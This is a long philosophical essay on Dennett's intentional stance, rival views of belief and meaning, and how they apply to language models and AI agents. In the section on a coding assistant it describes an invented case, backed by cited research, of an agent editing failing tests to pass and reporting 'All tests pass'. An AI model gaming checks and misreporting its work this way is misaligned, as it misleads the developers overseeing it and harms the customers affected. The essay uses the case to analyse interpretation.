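# Interpreting AI systems: Dennett's intentional stance and the participant perspective

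## The three stances and what interpreting a system can mean

The intentional stance is a way of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent. The predictor works out what the thing ought to believe and want, and expects it to act accordingly. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) set out the idea in 1971 alongside two other ways of predicting, one from a thing's physical make-up and one from its design. All three are for someone outside a system who wants to predict what it will do. Other philosophers, including P. F. Strawson and Jürgen Habermas, start instead from people dealing with each other, who ask for reasons, take offence and expect an answer.

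Both approaches matter for language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. People predict what these systems will do, as they do with other machines, but they also talk to them, and the systems reply, sometimes with reasons. It is an open question whether such exchanges require a kind of understanding that Dennett's scheme leaves out and, if so, whether the person or the machine must be capable of it.

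### An alarm clock and a chess computer

A stance is a strategy for making sense of a system, and each of Dennett's three rests on different assumptions and can fail in a different way. Someone taking the physical stance predicts a system's behavior from what it is made of, what acts on it and the laws of nature. Dennett's example in *True Believers* (1981) is a cook who knows what will happen to a pot left on the burner too long. The method works for anything in principle, but a complicated object requires more measurement and calculation than anyone can manage.

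People get round this by taking the design stance, in which they predict what a thing will do from what its makers built it to do, and assume that it works as it should. Almost anyone can look at the dial of an alarm clock and say when the clock will ring, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. The same stance suits hearts and kidneys, with evolution in place of the maker. It takes little effort, but it covers only designed behaviour, so predicting what an alarm clock will do when somebody pumps it full of liquid helium requires physics.

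The chess computer in Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) shows when the intentional stance is useful. An opponent who took the physical stance would have to trace the effects of each input through the whole machine until it printed a move. From the design stance, the opponent would follow the program's instructions line by line, which gives the right answer as long as nothing breaks. But the best programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. That leaves the intentional stance, from which the opponent expects the most rational move given the machine's goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence), its constraints (the rules) and its information about the position. The opponent might say that the computer won't take a knight because it knows it would then lose a rook, and it doesn't want to.

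This saves the opponent from studying the machinery, but it relies on the large assumption that the machine works as designed and that the design is as good as it could be. A loose wire or a programmer's oversight can make the prediction wrong. The prediction may also fail because the opponent has misjudged what information the machine has, or because the position has no single best move. Or the opponent may be too weak a player to find the best move, as every human player now is against a strong chess engine.

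One can also take the intentional stance towards the alarm clock and say that it believes it is seven o'clock and wants to wake you, but doing so doesn't help. *Making the “stance” explicit*, a forum essay on explaining AI systems, makes the same point about a thermometer, which one can describe as wanting to track the temperature, though the description is more complicated than it needs to be. Dennett expects the intentional stance to be useful where there is reason to think a system is well designed and the other two stances are impractical. He imagines a planet whose inhabitants look nothing like us. If natural selection has shaped them, a visitor can work out what they need and what they can detect, and start predicting their behaviour at once.

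The choice between stances is practical, and one person can move between them. In Dennett's example, the chess computer's opponent takes the intentional stance, the engineer who redesigns it takes the design stance, and the repairman takes the physical stance. None of them has to decide first whether the machine really has beliefs. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes the intentional stance as a strategy that assumes nothing about a system's real nature. By 1981, however, Dennett was defending the stronger view that anything whose behavior the strategy predicts reliably and in enough detail is a believer.

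### From predicting text to acting on files

Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of documents, a phase called pre-training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, explain why this produces more than a system that repeats text. The network needs some grasp of multiplication to continue a worked answer to "What is 347 × 28?" To continue a story in which David must write a reference for Linda, who is after the job he wants, it needs some model of what each of them knows and wants. The developers then give the network a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and have it write the Assistant's lines. Further training, called post-training, makes those lines more helpful and less harmful. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) lists the usual methods: training on selected conversations, rewarding answers that a model of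 human preferences scores highly, and training against a written specification of how the Assistant should behave.

On this account an assistant is a character that the network plays. Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic think it may be a mistake to attribute beliefs and goals to the network, but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as any reader does with David and Linda. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the account covers. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) likewise calls it a hypothesis, and some findings in *Story Imprinting* (2026) fit it badly. After training on stories about human characters, assistants picked up odd habits from them, such as mentioning bees or crows after an unrelated trigger. It is hard to see what coherent character from pre-training could have such a habit. So anyone who interprets "the system" should be ready to say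 whether they mean the network, the character or the whole running product.

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. A surrounding program reads the model's output, carries out any commands in it, such as opening a file or running code, and adds the results to the text that the model continues. The cycle repeats until the task is finished or the program stops it. The model can therefore delete a file or send a payment by writing a line of text.

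### A coding assistant that weakens the tests

Suppose a small firm's invoicing software miscalculates refunds. A developer asks a coding assistant, an AI agent with access to the firm's files, to fix the fault and make sure all the tests pass. A test is a short program that runs part of the software and compares the result with the right answer. Three of the forty tests fail. The assistant tries several repairs without success, then edits the three tests so that they accept any refund amount. It runs all forty again and reports, "All tests pass." The developer installs the new version, and customers receive incorrect refunds.

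The case is invented, but the behaviour is familiar. It is called reward hacking, which means meeting the measure of success without doing what the measure was for. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily cheat by editing the test files or hard-coding the expected answers. They observed explicit reward hacking by two commercial agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and misaligned behaviour by both of these and Google's Gemini CLI.

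The developer now has to interpret the assistant, which can mean five different things: predicting what it will do, explaining what it did, understanding what its report means, evaluating its conduct against a norm, and holding it answerable.

When we predict a system's behavior, we say what it will do on the next job, and the only test is whether the prediction comes true. *SpecBench* (2026) gives coding agents 30 large tasks, shows them one set of tests, withholds another, and compares the pass rates on the two sets. The gap between the pass rates grows as the tasks become more complex. A developer who knows this can expect more trouble from a big job than from a small one without having a view about why.

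To explain the incident, the developer has to adopt a stance, and several are available. One explanation, from the design stance, is the incentive that *SpecBench* describes. When passing the tests is the only feedback, an agent can take the easiest route to a pass. This doesn't imply that the assistant's goal is to pass tests. As the researcher Alex Turner has argued about reward in general, and *Making the “stance” explicit* repeats, training may favour behaviour that earns reward without producing a system that wants reward. From the intentional stance, the developer might suppose that the assistant wanted a clean result and cared nothing about refunds, or that it thought the three tests were mistaken. Both fit the incident equally well. To distinguish them, the developer could say before the next attempt that the tests are correct. An assistant that had merely misjudged the tests should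 then leave them alone.

The sentence "All tests pass" is literally true, since the assistant ran forty tests and forty passed. But programmers would take it to mean that the software now does what the tests were written to check, and that is false. To see this, the developer has to know what tests are for and what people rely on when they read such a report. No prediction of the assistant's behaviour would reveal it, because a program could learn to predict those exact words without helping the developer work out what can justifiably be concluded from them.

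Evaluation applies a norm, in this case that one shouldn't make a test pass by removing its contents. People can evaluate something without blaming it. If a calculator answers five to two plus two, they judge the answer wrong but don't resent the calculator. Gabor and colleagues had to evaluate many cases this way. They looked for edits to test files, ran extra tests that the agents had not seen, and used a language model as a judge. They then checked these methods against human review. The judge did very well in unambiguous cases, while the extra tests added little.

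Judging whether the assistant deceived the developer draws on several of these tasks, because deception involves a belief, a message and a breach of trust. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) follows Dennett in saying that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief lets us predict what it does. But it also warns that a change of context easily alters a language model's beliefs, and that models readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. An assistant may act as if it knows the tests are worthless in one session and as if it has no idea in the next.

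Finally, the developer may write, "Why did you change the tests?" This can be a way to get information, like reading an error log. It can also be a demand for justification, in which case the developer is trying to hold the assistant answerable. Something is answerable if it can properly be called on to justify what it did and to change in response. The assistant will almost certainly reply, very likely with an apology, and may restore the tests. It is much harder to say whether that counts as answering for what it did. *Conversing with a Conversational Agent* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of reciprocity. In interactional reciprocity, each contribution shapes the next, as plainly happens between the developer and the assistant. Normative reciprocity involves responsibility for what one has said, including the duty to defend it or to admit a contradiction, and the paper holds that we cannot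 automatically attribute this to language models.

### Observers and participants

Someone who only wants to describe, explain or predict the assistant's behaviour can do so from the observer perspective, without engaging with the assistant. The developer who demands a justification has taken up a participant stance, which means treating the assistant as a party to a shared practice, one that can be addressed, can answer and can be held to norms.

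The contrast between observer and participant is older than language models. Habermas drew it in a discussion of the human mind, which in his view grows out of the interplay between observing the world and participating in interaction. *AI enters public discourse* applies this idea to AI. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment" introduced what he called the reactive attitudes, such as resentment. *Who is responsible?* (2025), a study of blame for robot errors, counts the essay among the most influential papers on responsibility.

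In 1971, Dennett described an asylum attendant managing a patient who obsessively does the opposite of whatever anyone suggests. He wrote that their interaction is radically unlike normal relations between people, because the attendant has given up the intentional stance for a kind of design stance. A critic can reply that this explanation doesn't go far enough, because a clever manipulator may ascribe beliefs and desires very accurately and still never treat the other person as someone to reason with. If the critic is right, taking the intentional stance is not enough to make someone a participant. A person playing chess against a computer is an in-between case, because they predict the machine's moves as an observer would but also play against it, under rules that decide what counts as a move.

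### Who has to take part

Talk of a "participant perspective" on AI can express two different claims. The first is that a person must take part in human practices to interpret a system properly. The second is that the system itself must be able to take part in those practices.

The claim about the interpreter looks weak for prediction, since Dennett's visitor to another planet shares no customs with the inhabitants and brings only the ideas of rationality, perception and action. The claim is much stronger for meaning and evaluation. Suppose the assistant had made a smaller edit and changed the refund that one test expects on a 100-euro item from 119 euros to 116. The edit is a repair if the sales tax has just fallen from 19 to 16 per cent, and a cheat if it hasn't. The text of the edit is the same in both cases, and the difference depends on what the firm owes its customers and what it keeps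 tests for, which people learn by working and trading with others. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) takes a similar view of chatbots in general, holding that when users find empathy in a chatbot's replies, the human receiver does the interpreting, not the system, and draws on shared practices and judgements to do it.

Participants still set the standard for the language-model judge in *EvilGenie*, even though it recognised cheating without ever having held a job. It had learned from text that people wrote, and the researchers checked its verdicts against human review. Its success in unambiguous cases is weak evidence of how well it would judge edits like the one from 119 to 116, where the verdict depends on facts outside the code.

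The developer can see that "All tests pass" is misleading, and that weakening the tests broke a norm, even if the assistant is no more able to answer for its conduct than a calculator. Similarly, an accountant relies on years of professional practice to recognize a forged entry in a ledger, although the ledger takes no part in that practice. So the claim about the interpreter can be true of the coding case while the claim about the system is false. The fact that only a participant can understand the assistant's words doesn't make the assistant a participant. And even if the assistant can't answer for its report, the report can still mean something and can still mislead.

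The claim about the system matters when the developer wants to hold the assistant itself answerable. That requires evidence that the assistant can recognise a reason as a reason, stand by what it says, and act differently afterwards because of the criticism. Agency may also come in degrees. Strasser and Wilby, in *The AI-Stance*, accept that even very advanced artificial systems fail the demanding conditions that humans meet as partners in social interaction, but deny that all dealings with them amount to using a tool. They propose that some systems have a minimal kind of agency, enough for simple joint actions. The coding assistant might qualify, since it and the developer worked on the same fault. It would then be a partner in the repair, but whether it owes anyone an explanation for the refunds would remain an open question.

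## What the intentional stance claims about belief

Philosophers have tended to think about belief in one of two ways. For a realist, whether someone believes there is milk in the fridge is like whether they have a virus. It is a fact about what is inside them, which other people can guess at and a good enough science of the brain could settle. For an interpretationist, to have beliefs and desires is to be best interpretable as having them. Believing something is then more like having style or talent, which seems to depend partly on who is judging. In *True Believers*, Dennett claimed to be both a realist and an interpretationist. He argued that belief is perfectly objective, but that an observer can detect it only by taking the intentional stance and confirm it only by checking how accurate the resulting predictions are.

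### From beliefs and desires to an act

Suppose a mouse can see a cat on its left and a piece of cheese on its right. To predict which way it will go, Dennett's observer first assumes that the mouse is rational. The observer then attributes to it the beliefs it ought to have, given what it can see, and the desires it ought to have, given what mice need. The observer concludes that the mouse believes there is a cat on the left and cheese on the right, and that it wants to eat and to avoid cats. A rational creature with those beliefs and desires would go right, so the observer predicts that the mouse will go right.

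The observer can use the mouse's beliefs to predict what it will do only by assuming that it is rational. If the mouse believes "there is a cat on the left" and "if there is a cat on the left, I had better not go left", the observer must assume it will conclude that it had better not go left. If it might believe both things and go left anyway, the list of beliefs would predict nothing. On Dennett's view, the mouse only has to follow the rule of inference, not state it to itself. The prediction is the same whether the observer calls this a belief or a habit of inference.

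There are far more beliefs to assign to a person, and *True Believers* gives some rules for doing so. The interpreter should credit a person with believing all the truths that are relevant to their interests and that their experience has made available to them. A guest at a party could easily work out the ratio of people in glasses to people in trousers, but normally has no belief about it because the ratio doesn't matter to them. But nobody readily accepts "I didn't know the gun was loaded" from someone who stood there, wide awake, while it was being loaded. False beliefs need a special explanation, which consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, someone may believe a false rumour because they correctly believe that they heard it from a clever and honest friend.

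The basic desires are for things such as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and for whatever the person thinks will help to get them. Language allows much more specific desires. No observer could credit a silent diner with wanting a two-egg mushroom omelette and half a bottle of chilled white Burgundy. But Dennett also thinks that speech makes desires look more exact than they were, as if a customer who ordered baked beans had to say how many. He concludes that beliefs and desires may not be much like sentences stored in the head, even though people report them in sentences.

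The intentional stance seldom lets us predict exactly what an agent will do. A typical chess position has many legal moves but perhaps half a dozen reasonable ones, and the stance lets us narrow the prediction to those. Likewise, we can't use it to predict the exact words of a politician's speech, but we may be able to predict with some confidence that he will side with the unions against his own party.

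### Where norms enter

The interpreter assigns a system the beliefs and desires it ought to have and predicts the act that would be rational given them, so a prediction from the intentional stance rests on a norm. Dennett offers to bet that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians for seven times five, more than nine hundred would answer thirty-five. The prediction is testable, but he needs no theory of how mathematicians' brains work to make it. It is enough that thirty-five is the right answer and that mathematicians can find it and are willing to give it. He would make the same bet about any Martians we could talk to.

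Dennett concluded that the intentional stance can't serve as a finished psychology, because it takes for granted the intelligence that psychology is supposed to explain. When a scientist describes part of the brain as reading a signal, he calls this taking out a loan of intelligence, because the scientist still has to find a mechanism that does the job without a reader inside.

Creatures that talk are subject to another norm, that they should believe what they say they believe. When someone asserts something, others may therefore ask for evidence that it is true, or for signs in the speaker's behaviour that they really believe it. This norm is close to the demands that participants in a conversation make on one another, though Dennett treats it as a condition for ascribing beliefs to speakers at all.

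The norm of rationality and the norm of accurate avowal conflict when a person sincerely contradicts themselves. An interpreter has to either reject the person's word to preserve their rationality or accept it and credit them with an irrational set of beliefs. Dennett saw no stable way to decide between these options, and he didn't want to solve the problem by building a fixed amount of error into the concept of belief. His analogy was a population of weak chess players who make three illegal moves per game without noticing. We would say that they play chess and break its rules, not that they play a different game in which three illegal moves are allowed.

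### Stich on irrational believers

Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an essay from the early 1980s, argues that this theory cannot account for ordinary mistakes. An ideally rational believer accepts everything that follows from its beliefs, and people don't. An astronaut may know that his craft is near an asteroid yet forget to allow for it when he sets the controls. A boy at a lemonade stand may give a customer two cents too little in change. Dennett wrote in 1971 that when a prediction fails, we first suspect that the person lacked some information or wanted something unexpected. But the customer assumes that the boy isn't very good at sums yet, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him.

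Stich adds that people rely on such explanations when they assign blame. He imagines Oscar, a safety engineer whose data logically implied a danger sign before an explosion. Nobody could have known this until a professor proved a new theorem six months after the explosion, so Oscar has an excellent excuse for not believing what followed from his beliefs. Otto was told to evacuate the building if a red light flashed. He has no excuse if he remembers the instruction, sees the light and says that evacuating never occurred to him. We understand Oscar's failure because we would have failed in the same way. Stich concludes that we measure other people against ourselves rather than against an ideal.

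He also rejects the idea that evolution guarantees rationality, since natural selection favours useful beliefs, which need not be true. An animal that falls ill once after eating something and then avoids every similar food may acquire many false beliefs and live longer as a result.

Stich points out that Dennett's work contains a strict answer and a more relaxed one. On the strict answer, people can't be described in terms of beliefs where they aren't rational, and the interpreter has to use the design stance instead. Stich is right that this is hopeless as an account of the lemonade stand. On the relaxed answer, which Dennett adopts in *True Believers*, the interpreter starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward as circumstances require. People learn a great deal about each other's failings from experience, and they use this knowledge while still assuming that others are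 broadly rational. The customer still expects the boy to know what money is for and to hand over the two cents when he sees his mistake. It is harder to say what the boy believed about the subtraction while he was counting out the coins. Perhaps he accepted a false sum, or perhaps he lost his place and had no definite belief about it. Dennett holds that in such cases there may be no fact about exactly what a person believes, which is quite plausible here.

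The drawback of the relaxed answer is that some of the predictions now depend on knowing how a particular kind of creature goes wrong, which we can't work out from norms of rationality. We know a lot about how people go wrong, but little about how anything unfamiliar does. Stich's own proposal does no better with unfamiliar creatures, because if we understand beliefs by their similarity to our own, we can't easily describe what a creature with very different habits of inference believes.

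### Martians who need only physics

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a different problem. He imagined Martians so intelligent that they could predict everything we do from the motion of particles, much as an engineer predicts what a thermostat will do. They would not need the intentional stance. If being a believer means being predictable from that stance, we seem to be believers for each other but not for them.

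Dennett replies that these Martians would miss something real. If they watched a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, they could predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But he could have placed the same order with indefinitely many other movements, and the effect on the market would have been the same. A Martian who doesn't see what these movements have in common has missed a real regularity, however accurate its calculations are.

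Dennett then imagines a Martian competing with a human at prediction. Both watch and listen as Mrs Gardner answers the telephone. She learns that the caller is bringing the boss home within the hour, and asks the caller to pick up some wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian predicts this too, but only after calculating many other things, such as that the car will slow down at a junction five miles away and so avoid a collision. Because the Martian lacks the intentional stance, the human's success would look like magic to it.

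Dennett admits that the story has a flaw, because a Martian who enters a contest with a human already treats that human as having beliefs and wanting to win. Dennett concludes that anyone who observes, makes theories and communicates must take the intentional stance towards at least themselves, so the Martians must have the idea of belief even if they fail to apply it to us. An observer can choose whether to take the stance, but whether it would succeed is an objective matter.

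### What makes a pattern real

Ten years later, Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, tried to say what the Martians miss. He printed six images, or frames, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. Each row has ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, which produces five black bars. A computer program then misprinted a share of the dots in each frame. In the version reprinted in Bedau and Humphreys's anthology, the shares for frames A to F are 25, 10, 25, 1, 33 and 50 per cent. The bars are obvious in frame D, where only 1 per cent of the dots are wrong, and have vanished in frame F.

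Dennett decides which frames contain a pattern by asking how much information it would take to send each one to somebody else. A full record gives the colour of each of the 900 dots. This takes 900 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If the image is striped, the sender can describe the stripes briefly and then list the misprints. Picking out one dot among 900 takes about 10 bits, because ten yes-or-no questions can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. Frame D has about 9 misprints, so the list takes about 90 bits, far fewer than the full record. Frame B has about 90 misprints, so the list alone takes about 900 bits, as many as the full record.

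Under this simple code, frame B has no pattern, although anyone can see the bars. A better code captures the pattern by having the sender and receiver agree in advance on a numbered catalogue of all the ways to place 90 misprints among 900 dots. The sender can then transmit only the catalogue number, which takes about 420 bits. The following figures leave out the few bits needed to describe the bars.

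| Misprinted dots | Bits to list them one by one | Bits with the better code |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (1%) | 90 | about 70 |
| 90 (10%) | 900 | about 420 |
| 225 (25%) | 2,250 | about 730 |
| 297 (33%) | 2,970 | about 820 |
| 450 (50%) | 4,500 | about 900 |

The choice of code doesn't undermine the definition. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full record, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. Frames A to E pass that test and frame F fails. If someone wrote out the dots of frame B as a string of letters and digits, most people would see only a jumble, but the pattern would still be real because the stripes would make a shorter description possible.

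An approximate description is usually enough for prediction. A person guessing the next dot can bet on stripes and expect to lose some of the time. Someone predicting other people similarly treats some surprises as noise. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) objects that the practice of data scientists complicates Dennett's view of high-level models as compressed records of detailed behaviour. Summarising old data does differ from predicting new data, since a short description of what has happened so far may fail tomorrow. Dennett's examples involve bets because he needs patterns that continue.

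He moves from stripes to beliefs with the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway and played out on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell goes off. This rule is the whole physics of the grid, and anyone who applies it can predict the future perfectly. Yet people who watch the grid soon start to talk about "gliders", five-cell shapes that travel diagonally, and "eaters" that consume them. In principle, one could use such parts to build a computer that plays chess, in a pattern of roughly ten trillion cells. An observer who recognised the chess computer could predict its next configuration by looking for a good chess move, instead of updating trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks. The prediction could fail if the chess program had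 a fault or a stray glider hit the machinery. This is a stronger case than the Martians, because nothing in the grid is hidden or random, and someone who followed every cell could still fail to see the chess game.

### Rival interpretations and the charge of instrumentalism

If a pattern can leave out some of the data as noise, two people may find different patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines that Brown and Jones have each worked out what a woman, Ella, believes and wants. Both predict her behavior well over the long run, but they make mistakes on different occasions. Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones disagrees. Dennett says that even if she does, Brown didn't necessarily understand her better. Jones can treat his error as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster.

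The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperature in different numbers. Dennett thinks the comparison makes the problem look too easy, because Brown and Jones would place different bets. He still rejects any interpretation that survives only through wild excuses, such as that Ella took the bullets for chocolates in foil. But if two interpretations are equally compact and reliable, he sees no deeper fact that makes one of them right. In 1981 he had called this possibility practically negligible for human beings, since the more behaviour there is to account for, the fewer interpretations fit all of it. The example of Ella is still hard to accept, because it leaves unsettled what her friends would most want to know. Dennett concedes that the evidence would favour Brown in the last moments, but to see it coming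 earlier, they would have had to drop to the design or physical stance.

Examples like this leave Dennett open to the charge of instrumentalism, the view that beliefs are only useful fictions for making predictions. His own writing also gave critics plenty to cite. Stich quotes him calling beliefs "idealized fictions" in a calculus for predicting action. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote his sketch of a consensus among interpretationists that, strictly speaking, there are no such things as beliefs.

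He answers by comparing beliefs to centres of gravity. No one will find a centre of gravity by taking an object apart, but physicists have good reason to take such points seriously. They have no such reason to care about "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that contains every sock he has ever lost, although it is defined just as precisely. He argues that beliefs, like centres of gravity, help explain what happens. A sign reading "Free Lunch" draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo because of what passers-by come to believe when they see it, not because of its colour or typeface. His position, which he called mild realism, is weaker than the realism of Jerry Fodor, who expected to find beliefs as sentence-like structures in the brain, but it still treats the pattern as a fact about the world. By the end of *Real Patterns* he no longer cared whether people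 called this realism or instrumentalism.

Stich's best argument against Dennett concerns responsibility. Dennett had admitted that we would reconsider some people's moral standing if we found out that Martians were controlling them remotely. But these people's behaviour would be as predictable from the intentional stance as ever, so on his theory they should still be believers. Stich infers that when we hold people responsible, we assume something about what goes on inside them. One could reply on Dennett's behalf that the best interpretation would assign the beliefs to the Martians. That seems right, but the interpreter then has to look at what produces the behaviour as well as the behaviour itself.

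### The thermostat and the machine with every answer

The inside of a system matters in Dennett's own account too. He starts with a lectern. One might say it believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but Dennett doesn't count it as a believer, because everyone already knew it would stay where it was and attributing beliefs to it adds no predictive power. A thermostat is a slightly better candidate. One can say that it believes the room is too cold and wants the boiler on. But the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, and nothing in it is specifically about heat.

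Suppose that engineers give the thermostat eyes to see people shivering, ears to hear complaints, and enough geography to know that Winnipeg is cold in December. They also have it choose the fuel and buy from the cheapest reliable supplier. Its internal states will have to combine in many more ways, and the device will be hard to use for anything except heating rooms. If someone moves it to a new setting, it will detect the change and adjust. Dennett holds that there is no single moment in this process when real belief appears. In his view, a person differs from the thermostat only in degree, though the difference is enormous. When an interpretation has to predict more varied behaviour, the system must have more internal organisation to produce that behaviour.

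Ned Block challenged that last step. In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), he imagined a machine whose programmers have stored every sensible conversation of a fixed length, such as an hour. Whenever someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It could converse as well as a person, and the intentional stance would predict its replies. Block thought it obvious that the machine was no more intelligent than a toaster, and that all the intelligence it showed belonged to its programmers.

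Dennett's remarks on combinatorial explosion in *True Believers* offer a reply to Block, although Dennett doesn't mention him there. Adding ten per cent to what a system must handle can multiply its internal complexity many times over. If a conversation is only a hundred words long, with ten sensible choices for each word, the machine needs 10 to the power of 100 entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A real system that talks well must therefore generate its answers from a compact set of principles, as brains do and as language models do in their own way. Block had anticipated this objection and answered that his machine only has to be conceivable, because a definition of intelligence should give the right result in conceivable cases as well as real ones.

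Block is right that if a believer is defined as anything reliably predictable from the intentional stance, his machine is a believer. Dennett can still say that, in a world where no such machine could exist, varied and sensible behaviour is good evidence of complex internal organisation. That claim is useful, but it makes predictable behaviour evidence of belief rather than the definition of it.

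### Whether human meaning is original

Block's machine prints sentences whose meaning seems to come entirely from the people who wrote them. Many philosophers would say the same of any machine's output. A shopping list means milk and eggs because someone uses it that way, so its meaning is derived. On this view, the shopper's thoughts have original meaning, which doesn't come from anyone else. Philosophers call a thought's capacity to be about something "intentionality", so they call these two kinds of meaning original and derived intentionality.

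John Searle adds a further category, "as if" intentionality, for descriptions that are only a way of speaking, such as saying that a lawn is thirsty. He had argued in 1980 that running a program is not enough for understanding, because a person who knows no Chinese could answer Chinese questions perfectly by following a rulebook, without understanding a word. For Searle, saying that a chess computer has beliefs and desires is also only a way of speaking, however well it predicts the computer's moves. He concludes that Dennett has mistaken a useful metaphor for real intentionality.

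Dennett replies by denying that anyone has original intentionality. The thermostat's state is about a particular boiler because someone has connected it to that boiler. Dennett argues that a person's beliefs about a boiler also depend on that person's actual connections to the world. If someone instantly moved you to a perfect replica of Earth, you would think the same thoughts and could not tell that they no longer fitted the boiler in your cellar.

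Dennett developed the argument in "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987). A drinks machine built to accept American quarters ends up in Panama, where it accepts a local coin of the same size. Accepting that coin would have been a mistake in the United States, but it is correct in Panama once the owners choose the machine for this job, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett then asks you to imagine freezing yourself in a capsule until the twenty-fifth century and building a robot to protect it. The robot has to find energy, avoid dangers and deal with other robots for four hundred years without instructions, so it will need goals and plans that you never thought of. If all its meanings are still derived because you built it for your own survival, then so are ours, since natural selection built our bodies to preserve genes.

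Searle doesn't accept that evolution can pass meaning on to us, because he thinks natural selection has purposes only in the "as if" sense. This is a fair objection to the word "derived", but it also supports Dennett. If a process without purposes could produce creatures that mean things, then having a designer can't be what prevents a robot from meaning things. The two disagree about consciousness. Searle thinks a state can have real meaning only if it is conscious or could become so, and nothing in the story of the robot shows that it is conscious. Dennett's argument therefore removes one reason for denying that machines have beliefs, but it won't persuade anyone who accepts Searle's requirement.

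## The stances applied to language models and agents

An observer who takes the intentional stance towards a chatbot first has to decide which thing has the beliefs. This question doesn't arise for Dennett's robot, which is a single machine. With a chatbot, a company trains one network and runs copies of it on many computers, and millions of people hold separate conversations with those copies. The observer could take the stance towards the network, one conversation or the character that seems to be speaking, and might ascribe different beliefs in each case.

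### What people are talking to

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers rejects the trained model as what users talk to, because a model is a very long list of numbers and does nothing until a computer runs it. He also rejects the computer, because one machine usually serves many people at once and the provider can move a conversation to another machine between replies without the user noticing. A running copy of the model that passes from machine to machine seems more promising. But a service can also switch models halfway through a conversation, as Congdon observes of GPT-5 in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), and the user still seems to be talking to the same assistant.

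Chalmers settles on what he calls a thread, a series of steps in which each one starts from the conversation so far, with the latest lines added. The text of the conversation serves as the thread's memory. Suppose a machine in Virginia writes the first reply. When the user responds, the service sends the whole exchange to a machine in Texas, which writes the next reply. The work done in Texas is the successor of the work done in Virginia, so both belong to the same thread.

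*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, a forum essay, argues that something spread over several data centres can still be real, using an example from Chalmers. Many computers maintain an online shopping basket, but the customer can still put a book in it and find the book there later.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting conversation partner is an illusion. He compares a chatbot to a medical practice where patients see a different doctor each time. Each doctor may have a full transcript of the earlier appointments, but that doesn't make them the same doctor. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that different doctors have different memories and temperaments, whereas two copies of a network don't. They admit that this reply doesn't help when a service switches between different models, so they also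 argue that the character emerges in the conversation, as the user and the model each predict what the other will do, rather than existing inside the network.

Keeling and Street compare this with a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a rambling bard. An observer can predict the bard's next speech from what the bard wants, or equally well from Callum's desire to keep the game going and his knowledge of how the bard behaves. Thinking about Callum also explains the moments when he stops acting to argue about the rules. The players' two minds explain everything that four would, so Keeling and Street don't credit the queen and the bard with minds of their own.

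They argue that there is no Callum in the case of a chatbot. They cite early evidence from Marks and colleagues that, outside a dialogue, a fully trained model behaves much like one that has only had pre-training. Its output there may be structured data, which thinking about beliefs and desires does not help predict. They conclude that the design or physical stance suits the network, while the intentional stance suits the character.

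The assistant's character is more than a projection, because users can test their predictions about it. Two users can each predict whether a chatbot will refuse a request, then make the request and find out. The volleyball that a stranded man befriends in the film *Cast Away* never does anything that could prove a claim about its thoughts wrong, so two castaways would have no reason to agree about them. The fact that predictions about the character can be tested is a good reply to Birch if one accepts Dennett's test for real patterns. But the character can't explain everything the assistant does. When an assistant mentions bees after an unrelated trigger, we understand the lapse by knowing about its training.

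The question also determines what to interpret. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), by the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, examines how a chatbot uses the word "I". If the chatbot says "I" may improve once developers train on this conversation, the word must refer to something that outlasts the conversation. When it mentions what it said earlier, "I" refers only to the chatbot in this conversation, which could reasonably deny having said what another copy told someone else. Similarly, the developer with the broken refunds wants to know what the assistant in this session thought the tests were for, while the firm's owner, who is deciding whether to renew the subscription, wants to know about the model.

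### Quasi-beliefs

Chalmers avoids the dispute between Dennett and Searle by introducing a new term. On the view he calls quasi-interpretivism, a system has a quasi-belief that p if one can interpret its behaviour, under an appropriate scheme, as that of something that believes p. He defines quasi-desires in the same way. Interpretationists offer this same definition as a theory of belief itself, while Chalmers only stipulates what "quasi-belief" means. People who disagree about whether the coding assistant really believes anything can therefore agree that it quasi-believes the refund tests are wrong, and use that to predict its next edit.

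The prefix "quasi-" leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are real beliefs, so it does not imply that language models have *only* quasi-beliefs. Chalmers is more neutral on this point than Mallory, who in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023) treats conversation with chatbots as a kind of make-believe.

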